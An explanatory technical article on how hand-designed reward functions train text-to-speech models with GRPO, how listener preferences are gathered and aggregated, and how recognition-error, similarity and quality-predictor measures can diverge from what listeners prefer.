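# Hand-designed reward functions in reinforcement learning and how they match human preferences

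## What a hand-designed reward is and how it trains a generator

A text-to-speech model turns written text into spoken audio. Engineers can improve such a model by having it read the same sentence aloud several times, scoring each reading, and adjusting the model so that readings like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The rule that computes the score is called a reward function. It is hand-designed if people chose what it measures, how it turns each measurement into a number, and how much each number counts. Developers of speech, music and text generators use hand-designed rewards because training needs scores for far more outputs than listeners or readers could rate, though those people may not agree with the scores.

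*TTS-1 Technical Report* (Inworld, 2025) describes a typical case. Inworld's TTS-1 model produced eight readings for each prompt, which consisted of the text to speak and a short recording of the voice to imitate. A speech recogniser transcribed each reading, and the training code compared the transcript with the intended text. A speaker-verification network compared the voice with the one in the prompt's recording. A program called DNSMOS estimated how good the audio would sound to people. The code then put the three results on a common scale from 0 to 1 and added them with equal weights to give each reading a single score.

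The word error rate (WER) is the number of words that the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the text. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence gives a WER of 10%. For some languages, developers count characters instead, which gives the character error rate (CER). Speaker similarity is how close two recordings are in a numerical representation of the voice. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that listeners give a recording, usually from 1 to 5. DNSMOS is a MOS predictor, a model that estimates this average from the audio alone.

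Inworld's sum has no separate term for prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech. A flat reading and a lively one can contain the same correct words in the same recognisable voice. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) call WER and speaker similarity narrow proxies because a model can do well on both and still sound synthetic.

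### Imitation and reinforcement

Much like a text chatbot, TTS-1 predicts the next item in a sequence. Each item is an audio token, one of 65,536 possible codes, and fifty tokens make one second of sound, so a ten-second reading takes about 500 predictions. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible codes and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same prompt gives a somewhat different reading every time. In reinforcement learning, such a generator is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over all the outputs the model could produce for a prompt. Here, an output is one complete reading.

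Training a policy changes its probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by imitation. Inworld trained its model on about 200,000 hours of transcribed speech, raising the probability of each token in the real recording given the text and the tokens before it. SFT doesn't grade speech that the model itself produces, which Inworld gives as the reason for adding another stage. Fitting the recordings "may not align with human preferences for speech quality", and a model that has only learned to continue real audio will sometimes insert clicks, pops or unnatural noises when it continues its own.

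In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates outputs, a reward function assigns a number to each finished output, and the training algorithm makes outputs with higher numbers more likely. The algorithm uses only this number from the reward function. Cai and colleagues, for instance, keep their scoring networks frozen and send no gradient (the signal used to adjust a network's parameters) back through them. The reward function therefore doesn't have to be a smooth formula. It can be a count of wrong words or almost anything else an engineer can program, which makes it practical to write rewards by hand.

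Researchers trained generators with hand-designed rewards before today's speech models existed. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the practice through translation, captioning and summarisation systems of the 2010s, which researchers rewarded for word overlap with a reference text. Some of those systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored highly.

### Group relative policy optimization, step by step

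Inworld, Cai and colleagues, and many other speech developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy would do on average. Training uses this estimate to distinguish better-than-usual outputs from worse ones. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's score with the group's average.

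Suppose the policy produces four readings of one sentence and the reward function gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. GRPO subtracts it from each reward and then divides by the spread of the group, its standard deviation. To get the spread, square the four differences (0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09), average them (0.05) and take the square root (about 0.224). The result for each reading is its advantage:

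advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Reading | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

The next step changes the probabilities. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes the update as the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. In GRPO that number is the advantage. Reading D has a positive advantage, so its tokens become more probable. Reading A has an equally large negative advantage, so its tokens become less probable. Readings B and C have a third as much effect. Every token in a reading has the same advantage, so if reading D contains a mangled syllable, the update makes that syllable more probable too. Only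 other groups, in which readings with the mangled syllable score worse than readings without it, can undo the mistake.

Finally, the algorithm limits how much the policy changes, because training often takes more than one step on the same batch of readings, and a few large steps in a row can ruin a policy. The code tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy produced the reading. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 0.10 gets no further push up once it reaches 0.12 in a high-scoring reading, and no further push down once it falls to 0.08 in a low-scoring one. Many systems also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's whole distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the one produced by SFT.

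Inworld does not divide by the spread, so its advantages for the four readings would be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The argument for leaving this step out comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which found that the division gives prompts different weights in training, depending on how much their rewards vary. For example, with the division, rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 produce exactly the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although a gap of 0.002 between two readings may be only measurement noise. Lambert notes that the division can also help. When only one of many attempts at a hard problem succeeds, the spread is small, and the extra weight may be just what the model needs. This seems to matter more in mathematics, where rewards are mostly 0 or 1, than in speech, where small differences in score are common and often mean little.

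With or without the division, only comparisons within a group matter. Adding 10 to all four rewards, for example, doesn't change the advantages. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. They show that the update is largest when a group splits evenly between right and wrong answers, and zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. On a large collection of mathematics problems, they put the share of groups that produce no update at 44% when the group size is eight.

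In speech, four dreadful readings can therefore produce the same advantages as four excellent ones, and training will then reinforce the least dreadful. The reward has to put readings of the same sentence in the right order, with roughly the right gaps, but it does not have to be right about how good each reading is in absolute terms. If the recogniser always misspells an unusual surname, every reading of the sentence loses the same amount and the loss cancels. But if it transcribes slow, over-articulated speech a little more reliably than relaxed speech, the error differs from reading to reading and does not cancel. It would then push the policy toward over-articulation in sentence after sentence, whatever listeners think of the result.

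### What makes a reward hand-designed

In a hand-designed reward, people choose the measures, formulas and weights, though some of the measures may themselves be trained models. Inworld's combined experiment used three measures with equal weights. In one stage of their training, Cai and colleagues gave recognition accuracy a weight of 0.7 and speaker similarity a weight of 0.3. *GROW* (2026), another speech system, scores readings on the same two properties. An engineer could change any of these weights by editing a line of code.

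A learned reward model comes about differently. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and record which one they prefer, and a network trains on many such pairs until it gives the preferred output the higher number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the network's numbers for two outputs, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

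P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a gap of 1 corresponds to about 73% and a gap of 0 to an even chance. Nobody has to specify what makes an output good. A practical way to tell the two kinds of reward apart is to ask what happens when listeners turn out to disagree with the score. With a learned reward model, developers collect more judgements and retrain it. With a hand-designed reward, somebody has to work out what the formula leaves out and rewrite it.

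Some rewards only check whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a language model on mathematics problems by comparing its final answer with the known one, and on programming problems by running the code against prepared tests. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls these rule-based rewards and notes that others call them verifiable rewards. People write these rules too, so they are also hand-designed in a loose sense, but their scores relate to the goal differently. A correct answer in arithmetic is what people want, or very nearly, whereas a low word error rate is only a sign of one thing they want from a voice. Prosody has no answer key, as the title of *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) indicates.

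A reward that a computer can calculate exactly is not always checkable in this sense. DeepSeek-AI's model tended to mix Chinese and English in its written reasoning, so the developers added a hand-designed reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. That share can be counted exactly, but it is only a proxy for readability. Adding the reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because it matched what human readers prefer. The same system also used exactly checkable rewards and a learned reward model for helpfulness, although another language model, not a person, judged the learned model's 66,000 preference pairs.

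An evaluation metric also gives outputs a score, often the same one used as a reward. Gehrmann distinguishes the two by their use, since a metric monitors how good a system is and a reward supplies the signal that changes it. Inworld used DNSMOS in three ways. It discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of its candidate fine-tuning recordings, compared versions of its audio decoder by their scores, and then made DNSMOS a third of the reward. The program was identical each time, but a training algorithm searched for outputs that raised the score only in the last case. Gehrmann connects this use to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

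### A sum that contains human ratings

The definition comes under strain when human judgements enter through the parts. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, trained models that clean up noisy recordings, using this reward:

reward = DNSMOS + (1 − WER) + UTMOS

The word error rate comes from a speech recogniser, which is a large trained network. UTMOS predicts mean opinion scores (MOS) and was trained on listeners' ratings. One could reasonably object that a score based so heavily on human opinion should be called a learned reward rather than a hand-designed one.

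The objection is right that the reward has learned parts, but by the definition above it is still hand-designed. UTMOS learned to predict the ratings that listeners gave to recordings. Berdoz and colleagues, not the listeners, gave UTMOS the same weight as DNSMOS and decided how many recognition errors to accept in exchange for a gain in naturalness. They made these decisions when they wrote the formula, even though it has no coefficients, because a MOS predictor can change the total by as much as four points while the recognition term seldom changes it by more than one.

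The line is less clear when UTMOS is the only reward, as in one of the comparison runs by Berdoz and colleagues. That reward is a single network trained on people's ratings, and it is hand-designed in little more than the sense that somebody chose it. The final training stage of Cai and colleagues is also mixed, because it adds a critic trained on a listening study to the hand-weighted score for accuracy and similarity. Such cases are probably best described part by part, stating which numbers came from human judgements, which outputs those judgements were about, and which numbers came from an engineer.

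Reinforcement learning usually raises the reward score. After the full training, TTS-1's word error rate on a set of English test sentences was 6.3%, against 7.9% after SFT alone. But word error rate was part of the reward, so the improvement shows that training did what it was designed to do, not whether listeners liked the result. Inworld also held a blind vote, with about 20 annotators and over 400 votes, that compared its two finished models with each other and with commercial rivals. The vote didn't include the SFT-only versions, so it cannot show whether the reward stage made the voices more pleasing.

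Berdoz and colleagues tested that comparison with 21 listeners, who preferred the model trained on the three-part sum to the one with no reinforcement learning in 71% of direct comparisons. The model trained on DNSMOS alone came last of the five versions, below the one with no reinforcement learning. Each listener made only ten comparisons, spread over ten pairings of models, so the individual percentages are uncertain. Still, the same listeners judged that one reward improved the model and the other made it worse, even though the two rewards were built from overlapping parts. Any hand-designed reward therefore has to be tested to find out whether people prefer the results when the score rises.

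## How the preferences of listeners are collected

Developers test whether people prefer a generator's output by playing it to listeners and recording their answers. They can play one clip and ask for a grade, play two and ask for a choice, or put several on one screen and ask for a grade on each. Two systems that appear equal in one of these tests can differ in another, so a report that listeners liked a system is of little use unless it describes the test.

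### Grading one clip at a time

In a MOS test, listeners grade one clip at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The test is easy to extend to another system, because only that system's clips need to be added and no listener has to hear every system. It also reveals large faults, since almost all listeners will give a 1 or 2 to a voice that buzzes or drops words.

MOS is much worse at separating good systems from each other. If most clips deserve a 4 or a 5, a listener who notices a slightly odd pause has no grade in between to give. Lechler and Balić (2025) add in *MUSHRA-1S* that the end labels, "bad" and "excellent", cover a wider range of quality than the middle ones, so clips of noticeably different quality get the same top grade. In one experiment, they tested four high-quality codecs (programs that compress speech and rebuild it). The MOS grades could not separate any codec from the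 one closest to it in score, while side-by-side ratings spread the codecs further apart.

The same crowding affects text-to-speech. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025), Bailly, André and colleagues cite the latest Blizzard Challenge, a recurring public comparison of speech systems. Listeners who graded isolated sentences could not tell current synthetic speech from human recordings, but closer comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses. Yang, Wang and colleagues warn in *Position* (2026) that near this ceiling the grades also become sensitive to listeners' biases and personal tastes. Listeners may therefore clearly prefer one of two systems that both score 4.5.

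Listeners tend to spread their grades over the range of quality they hear in a session, so a decent clip scores higher among bad clips than among excellent ones. Their expectations also rise over the years as they hear better synthetic speech. Comparing mean opinion scores (MOS) across studies is therefore risky, especially when papers leave out details of the listening test. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the scale's labels, its increments or the instructions to listeners.

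### Choosing between two clips

In a pairwise test, the listener hears two systems read the same sentence, without knowing which is which, and picks one. Small differences show up because the listener doesn't have to translate them into a grade. Two systems that would both get a 4.5 can split the votes 70 to 30. In a variant called comparison MOS, the listener rates how much better one clip is than the other, from −3 to +3. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for speech generators, describes this variant as particularly useful when absolute scores may cluster near the top of the scale.

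Asking listeners to choose between two systems doesn't measure how good either one is, because two bad systems can split the votes exactly as two excellent ones do. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) partly solved this in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* by also offering "both good" and "both bad" as answers. Testing every pair also takes much more work as systems are added, because five systems make 10 pairs and twenty make 190.

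Listeners hear the two clips one after the other, so the order matters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second. Playing each pair in one order to half the listeners and in the reverse order to the other half cancels this effect in the average, though it still affects each vote.

### Rating several clips side by side

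In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), the listener gets a labelled human recording and several unlabelled clips of the same sentence, and rates each unlabelled clip on a slider from 0 to 100. Most of these clips come from the systems under test, but one is a second copy of the human recording (the hidden reference) and one is a deliberately degraded version of it (the anchor). The listener can replay and switch between clips before finalizing the ratings. Someone who gives the hidden reference a low score probably isn't listening carefully, and the researchers can drop that person's data.

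Listeners can compare all the versions directly, so they notice small differences, and the 100-point scale lets them show how large each one is. This takes effort. The international standard allows at most twelve clips on a screen and ideally seven, and Lechler and Balić find five or six best for listeners recruited online. The choice of anchor can also change the result. In Lechler and Balić's variant, where listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed reference and anchor, a codec called Stablecodec scored below a rival when the anchor was poor and above it when the anchor was better. They could not fully explain the reversal.

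Engineers widely use the MUSHRA listening test for codecs, which are supposed to reproduce a recording. Text-to-speech is different because a sentence can be read well in many ways, and the human recording is only one of them. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. Listeners marked synthetic clips down for differing from the labelled recording, even when the clips were as good or better, so the test underrated the best systems. The study tried two changes. One was to stop telling listeners which clip was the human recording, which gave synthetic clips a fair chance of scoring higher. The other was to give listeners detailed criteria instead of asking for a general score, which reduced the differences between raters. A design that combined the two changes kept both benefits.

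### Turning votes into ratings

Pairwise tests produce a pile of wins and losses, which researchers usually condense into one number per system with the Bradley–Terry model. The same formula trains learned reward models, but here each number is the strength of a whole system and not the score of a single output. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then usually convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this by multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adding 1500. On this scale the formula becomes

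expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first system's rating minus the second's. For a gap of 40 points, 10^(−0.1) is 0.794, and 1/1.794 gives 56%. For a gap of 396 points, 10^(−0.99) is 0.102, and 1/1.102 gives 91%. A 40-point lead may look decisive on a leaderboard, but listeners would still choose the lower-ranked system 44 times out of 100. Only gaps have a meaning. Adding 500 to every rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating of 1,100 on one leaderboard and 1,100 on another have nothing to do with each other.

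Some leaderboards update the ratings after every vote. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares speech-to-speech models, starts each model at 1000 and adds 4 × (result − expected win rate), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. With this method, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing language models' answers to scientific questions, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, counting half of the ties as wins for each model.

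The method assumes that a single strength per system explains all the votes, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. But listeners could reasonably choose A over B for clarity, B over C for warmth and C over A for pacing, and no set of strengths can reproduce those choices.

Ratings based on few votes are very uncertain. For example, Berdoz and colleagues found a 71% preference for their three-part reward, which amounts to roughly 15 votes out of 21. This is an Elo lead of 159 points, but the usual 95% interval runs from 0 to about 318 points, equivalent to win rates of 50% to 86%. With a hundred times as many votes and the same share of wins, the interval would shrink to roughly 143 to 176 points. Fitting all pairings together reduces the uncertainty somewhat, because votes on A against B and on B against C also provide information about A against C.

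These intervals treat every vote as independent, but votes from the same person usually are not. *TontaubeV1* (2026) had 40 listeners make ten choices each between its speech model and a rival, Fish Audio S2 Pro. TontaubeV1 won 281 of the 400 choices, or 70%. A few enthusiasts could have produced much of that lead, so the paper also counted how many listeners preferred each model. Five listeners split their votes evenly, and 31 of the other 35 chose TontaubeV1 more often. This is much stronger evidence than the nearly identical percentage from 21 votes.

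### What the listeners were asked

The same listener can prefer different voices depending on the question, without contradiction. Suppose one system reads a sentence in a warm, entirely human voice but stresses the wrong word, while another sounds faintly metallic but gets the stress right. Many people would probably say the first is more natural, but they might well choose the second if asked which has better pitch and flow. If asked which they would use, they would first have to know the purpose. Someone choosing a voice for a navigation system, for example, might care most about how clearly it pronounces street names.

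"Natural" is the most common of these words and perhaps the least clear. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, describe it as a many-sided quality that researchers have long left listeners to interpret. Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, ran an ordinary listening test, then asked the participants what they had taken the word to mean and sorted the answers into a list of different aspects. Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014), in *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, found that even real speech varies in naturalness, with listeners considering speech from a spontaneous conversation more natural than sentences read aloud.

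Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, measured how much the wording changes the grades. They recruited 160 native speakers of English and 160 native speakers of Japanese to grade English sentences that American and Japanese speakers had recorded. Each listener got one of four questions. These are the average grades for the recordings that the researchers had cleaned of noise but not processed further:

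| How … does it sound? | English listeners, American speakers | English listeners, Japanese speakers | Japanese listeners, American speakers | Japanese listeners, Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4.28 | 2.75 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| human-like | 3.95 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| natural as native speech | 3.96 | 2.51 | 4.18 | 2.78 |
| natural as non-native speech | 3.96 | 2.91 | 3.54 | 3.10 |

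All of these recordings were of human speakers, yet English listeners gave the Japanese speakers only 2.75 for naturalness. Asking about human-likeness instead cut the difference in scores between the two groups of speakers from 1.53 to 1.06 for English listeners, and from 0.90 to 0.35 for Japanese listeners. The study also had three programs resynthesise each recording. Comparing such programs is the test's more usual purpose, and listeners separated them most clearly when they judged human-likeness.

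Anand and colleagues had more than 1,900 listeners in India make over 120,000 comparisons between seven systems in ten languages. Listeners first chose the better clip overall. The software locked this choice before asking about intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise and hallucinations (skipped words or unintended sounds). A classifier given only these six detailed answers correctly predicted the overall choice in 86% of comparisons in languages it had not been trained on. Its predictions depended most on expressiveness and intelligibility and least on noise and hallucinations.

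Noise and skipped words had little influence on listeners' preferences because most of the seven systems rarely produced them. The same listeners would presumably have cared a great deal about skipped words if the systems had often skipped them, so these results don't show how to weight a reward.

### Liking a voice and liking the synthesis

When each system speaks in its own default voice, a listener may vote for a pleasant speaker rather than better synthesis, and the votes don't show which. A developer could then gain rating points by hiring a different voice actor, without improving the model. Anand and colleagues limited the problem by comparing only voices of the same gender, but listeners' taste in voices can still have a large effect on their votes.

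A stricter solution is to have both systems imitate the same recording. The TontaubeV1 test did this, and also told listeners to ignore the voice and recording quality and consider only how well the pauses, emphasis and rhythm fitted the text. Cai and colleagues also held the voice constant in the listening study behind their critic. This comparison is more relevant for judging a reward, because all the readings in a GRPO group imitate the same voice and the reward can only distinguish between ways of speaking in it. However, a matched-voice test leaves out the appeal of the voices themselves, which is part of what someone pays for when buying a product with a fixed set of voices.

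### How many listeners are enough

Speech researchers have often used very few listeners. In *Are we using enough listeners?* (2015), Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter counted the listeners in papers from the previous year's Interspeech, a major speech conference. Of 46 preference and mean opinion score (MOS) tests, 18 had ten listeners or fewer and another 10 had between 11 and 20. They then used data from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, which had 194 listeners, to test how closely smaller samples matched the full results. About 30 paid listeners in sound booths were enough to reproduce the naturalness ranking almost exactly. They advised at least 30 listeners and 150 judgements for each MOS, and considerably more for online tests, where unpaid volunteers had given noisier grades.

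Those figures apply to the score of a whole system. Developers who want to train on the judgements need them for single clips or preference pairs, where the requirement is different. Broukhim and colleagues studied this with 100 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, each with two answers. One group read the answers and another heard them in a synthetic voice, and both rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100. The researchers computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text, both poor by the usual standards.

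Averaging over several raters helps in a predictable way. If r is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of r = 0.31, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.64 (moderate) and the average of nine has 0.80 (good). Broukhim and colleagues report 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text with about nine raters each, a difference that could be due to chance. The same voice read every answer, so their listeners were judging what the answers said. Judgements of prosody might need more or fewer raters.

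Listeners and readers also disagreed about which answer was better. The two groups' averages favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose when the researchers looked only at prompts with a clear winner, so near-ties explain part of the mismatch. Even so, developers risk misjudging listeners' preferences when they convert preference pairs from text to speech and keep the judgments people made while reading.

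Researchers can rank systems with fewer ratings per clip, because the errors on individual clips partly cancel. Lechler and Balić found that a codec's average score over 100 recordings became stable with about six responses per recording, though they suggest fifteen where precision matters. In Anand and colleagues' data, the order of seven systems became stable with about 100 raters, but even with 200 raters, a stable order required around 1,000 different sentences. The scores remained uncertain after the order had become stable, so small gaps between systems ranked next to each other meant little.

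### Whose preference is it?

One could object that there is no single human preference for a reward to match, because people differ and so do the uses of speech. Bailly and colleagues point out that speech translation should preserve the speaker's identity, while voice anonymisation should hide it, so the same output would not suit both. They also question treating recorded human speech as the ideal, because people adapt to their listeners as they talk and a recording cannot.

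The evidence supports a weaker form of the objection, in which listeners share some preferences widely but disagree about systems of similar quality. In Anand and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first in nine of the ten languages and in all or nearly all kinds of text, while the open-source IndicF5 stayed near the bottom. Onda and colleagues' two groups of listeners ranked the resynthesis programs in largely the same order, though they graded accents differently. But several of the middle-ranked systems in Anand and colleagues' study ranked differently from one language to the next, and the system that came fifth overall did best on a set of deliberately difficult sentences. The versions of a model before and after training on a reward are often about as close in quality as these middle-ranked systems.

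Averages hide such disagreements. A 50–50 vote can come from listeners who hardly notice a difference or from two camps with strong, opposite tastes. Adding raters does not show which is the case, because a reliable average only means that another sample from the same population would produce a similar one. The average of Broukhim and colleagues' nine raters, all from the United States, reached a reliability of 0.81 even though any single rater's judgments predicted the others' poorly. Wester and colleagues saw a related problem with speech experts, who found many clear differences between systems but did not always rank them as other listeners did.

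Developers can keep more of this information by reporting results separately. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark with about 130,000 rated clips, reports a score for each quality it measures instead of one combined score. GRPO needs a single number for each reading, so a reward function cannot keep the scores separate, and somebody has to decide whose judgement that number should follow. For the accented recordings, a simple average of the English listeners' 2.75 and the Japanese listeners' 3.33 would be 3.04, which matches neither group's rating.

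## The measures that make up a speech reward

Most speech rewards use some combination of recognition error, speaker similarity and predicted quality. These measures correspond to complaints a listener might make that the voice got a word wrong, doesn't sound like the right person, or sounds noisy or artificial. Engineers often take the programs that compute them from other jobs, such as transcribing meetings, checking a caller's identity or testing noise filters, and the original job explains much of what each measure misses.

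### Recognition error

To compute the word error rate (WER), the scoring code lowercases the transcript and the intended text, removes punctuation, and aligns the two. If the text is "the ship leaves at nine" and the transcript is "the sheep leaves at at nine", one word has changed and one is extra. That makes two errors against a five-word text, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Because extra words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. A voice that says a five-word sentence three times instead of once adds ten words, for a WER of 200%.

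WER is good at catching skipped, repeated and garbled words, which almost any listener would object to. But it weights all words equally, so losing "not" counts as much as losing "the", and Yang and colleagues criticise it for not measuring whether the key information is conveyed. A transcript also doesn't record how the voice said the words.

The penalty for a mistake also depends on the length of the sentence. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), for instance, reports an average of per-utterance error rates, so one wrong word in a four-word sentence counts ten times as much as one in a forty-word sentence. A reward that scores readings one at a time weights mistakes the same way.

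### From errors to a reward

Training needs a number that rises as speech improves, but WER falls, so engineers have to choose a formula to convert it. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* uses exp(−2.5 × WER), with WER written as a decimal fraction. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − WER for English. Cai and colleagues use 1 − WER/2, which the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) adopts for a voice-cloning model small enough to run on a phone.

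| WER | exp(−2.5 × WER) | 1 − WER | 1 − WER/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.550 |
| 98% | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.510 |
| Gain from 10% to 2% | 0.172 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Gain from 98% to 90% | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

When WER falls from 10% to 2%, the reward rises by about 0.17, 0.08 or 0.04, depending on the formula. The last two figures come from the straight-line formulas, 1 − WER and 1 − WER/2, which differ only in slope. They produce identical advantages if recognition is the only measure and the algorithm divides by the group's spread. If the reward includes other measures, halving the slope has the same effect as halving recognition's weight.

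The exponential formula also rewards an improvement of eight points nine times as much near the top of the scale as near the bottom, while a straight line rewards both equally. Suppose four readings of a sentence have WERs of 0%, 5%, 10% and 100%. With either straight line, GRPO with division by the spread gives them advantages of 0.70, 0.58, 0.45 and −1.73. The failed reading accounts for most of the spread, and the perfect reading is only 0.24 ahead of the one with 10% errors. With the exponential formula, the advantages are 0.88, 0.55, 0.26 and −1.69, and that lead grows to 0.62.

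The linear reward, 1 − word error rate (WER), puts more of the training signal into rare complete failures, while the exponential reward, exp(−2.5 × WER), puts more into the small slips that a mostly good model still makes. One completely failed reading loses as much reward as twenty readings with 5% errors under the linear formula, and as much as about eight under the exponential one. Either emphasis could suit listeners, depending on the use. In an audiobook, one sentence of babble is probably worse than a slightly wrong word every few minutes, but a voice that reads out telephone numbers has failed if it gets a single digit wrong.

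The formulas also differ when WER exceeds 100%. The formula 1 − WER reaches zero at 100%, so if the code sets negative rewards to zero, a reading with every word wrong scores the same as one that also rambles for another twenty seconds. Dividing WER by 2 means the reward doesn't reach zero until 200%, so training can still favour the shorter failure. The exponential formula never reaches zero, but it gives 0.08 at 100% and 0.007 at 200%, which is a small difference for a fault that listeners would easily notice.

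### Recognisers from the same family

Clark and colleagues tested their model on 55 sets of sentences in 35 languages. Speech recognisers transcribed its output with an average error rate of 6.7%, against 9.5% for recordings of real people. The lower rate doesn't mean that the model speaks more clearly than people do. For every language except English, the test used the same recogniser as the reward. Training lowered the model's error rate from 8.0% to 6.7%, but some of that improvement may be specific to this recogniser and not appear with others.

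Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, found a similar dependence without any training. In best-of-N selection, a speech model reads a sentence N times and a recogniser picks the reading whose transcript is closest to the text. They had a system called F5-TTS read 1,127 sentences, let different recognisers choose the best of three readings, and had other recognisers measure the WER of the chosen ones:

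| Recogniser that chose the reading | WER by Whisper | WER by wav2vec 2.0 | WER by HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first reading) | 2.06% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| Distil-Whisper, large | 1.88% | 1.45% | 1.74% |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 1.99% | 1.41% | 1.74% |

Distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper, appears to choose better when errors are measured with Whisper, while the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model appears to choose better when they are measured with wav2vec 2.0. The gaps are small in absolute terms, but so is the possible improvement. Measured with Whisper, always choosing the best of the three readings would have lowered the WER to 1.42%. Distil-Whisper achieved 26% of that possible gain, and the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model achieved only 8%.

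Yu and Kang then used recognisers from both families to rank ten readings and chose the one with the best average rank. This cut WER, averaged over the three evaluators, from 1.83% to 1.61%, a 12% relative reduction. Distil-Whisper alone reached the same average with ten readings, so combining families did not lower WER further, but it did make the gain more even. With five readings, only average ranking produced a statistically significant improvement on all three evaluators.

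The cause is still unclear. In a pilot with 500 sentences, two members of the Whisper family with almost identical internal representations tended to rank the selection methods in opposite orders, so "same family" may be too simple a description. The experiment also used only one speech model and no listeners. Still, GRPO compares readings by their transcripts in much the same way throughout training, so developers would be wise to evaluate the result with a recogniser unrelated to the one in the reward.

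### Errors that belong to the recogniser

Names and unusual words are a particular problem because recognisers often get them wrong even when people say them. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran a recogniser on human recordings of 500 audiobook sentences. It missed 1.5% of the common words but 33% of the very rare ones, those that occur less than about once in three million words. On a second collection with more names and numbers, it missed 67% of the very rare words.

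They then had two text-to-speech systems read each of the audiobook sentences several times, and counted a word as an error if the recogniser missed it in every version. They left out words that no recogniser could transcribe even from the human recording. By this count, the two systems got 10% and 13% of the very rare words wrong. When two recognisers from other families also had to miss the word, these apparent error rates fell by about two thirds, to 3.4% and 4.7%. Some drop was inevitable, since requiring three recognisers to fail can only lower the count.

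Even the lower figures may be too high, because around half of the remaining errors, across all word frequencies, could be spelling variants that sound the same, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Others look like real mispronunciations. For example, all three recognisers usually transcribed one system's "Phoebe" as something like "fuby" or "pube". Borodin and colleagues had prepared a listening test to settle such cases but had not yet run it.

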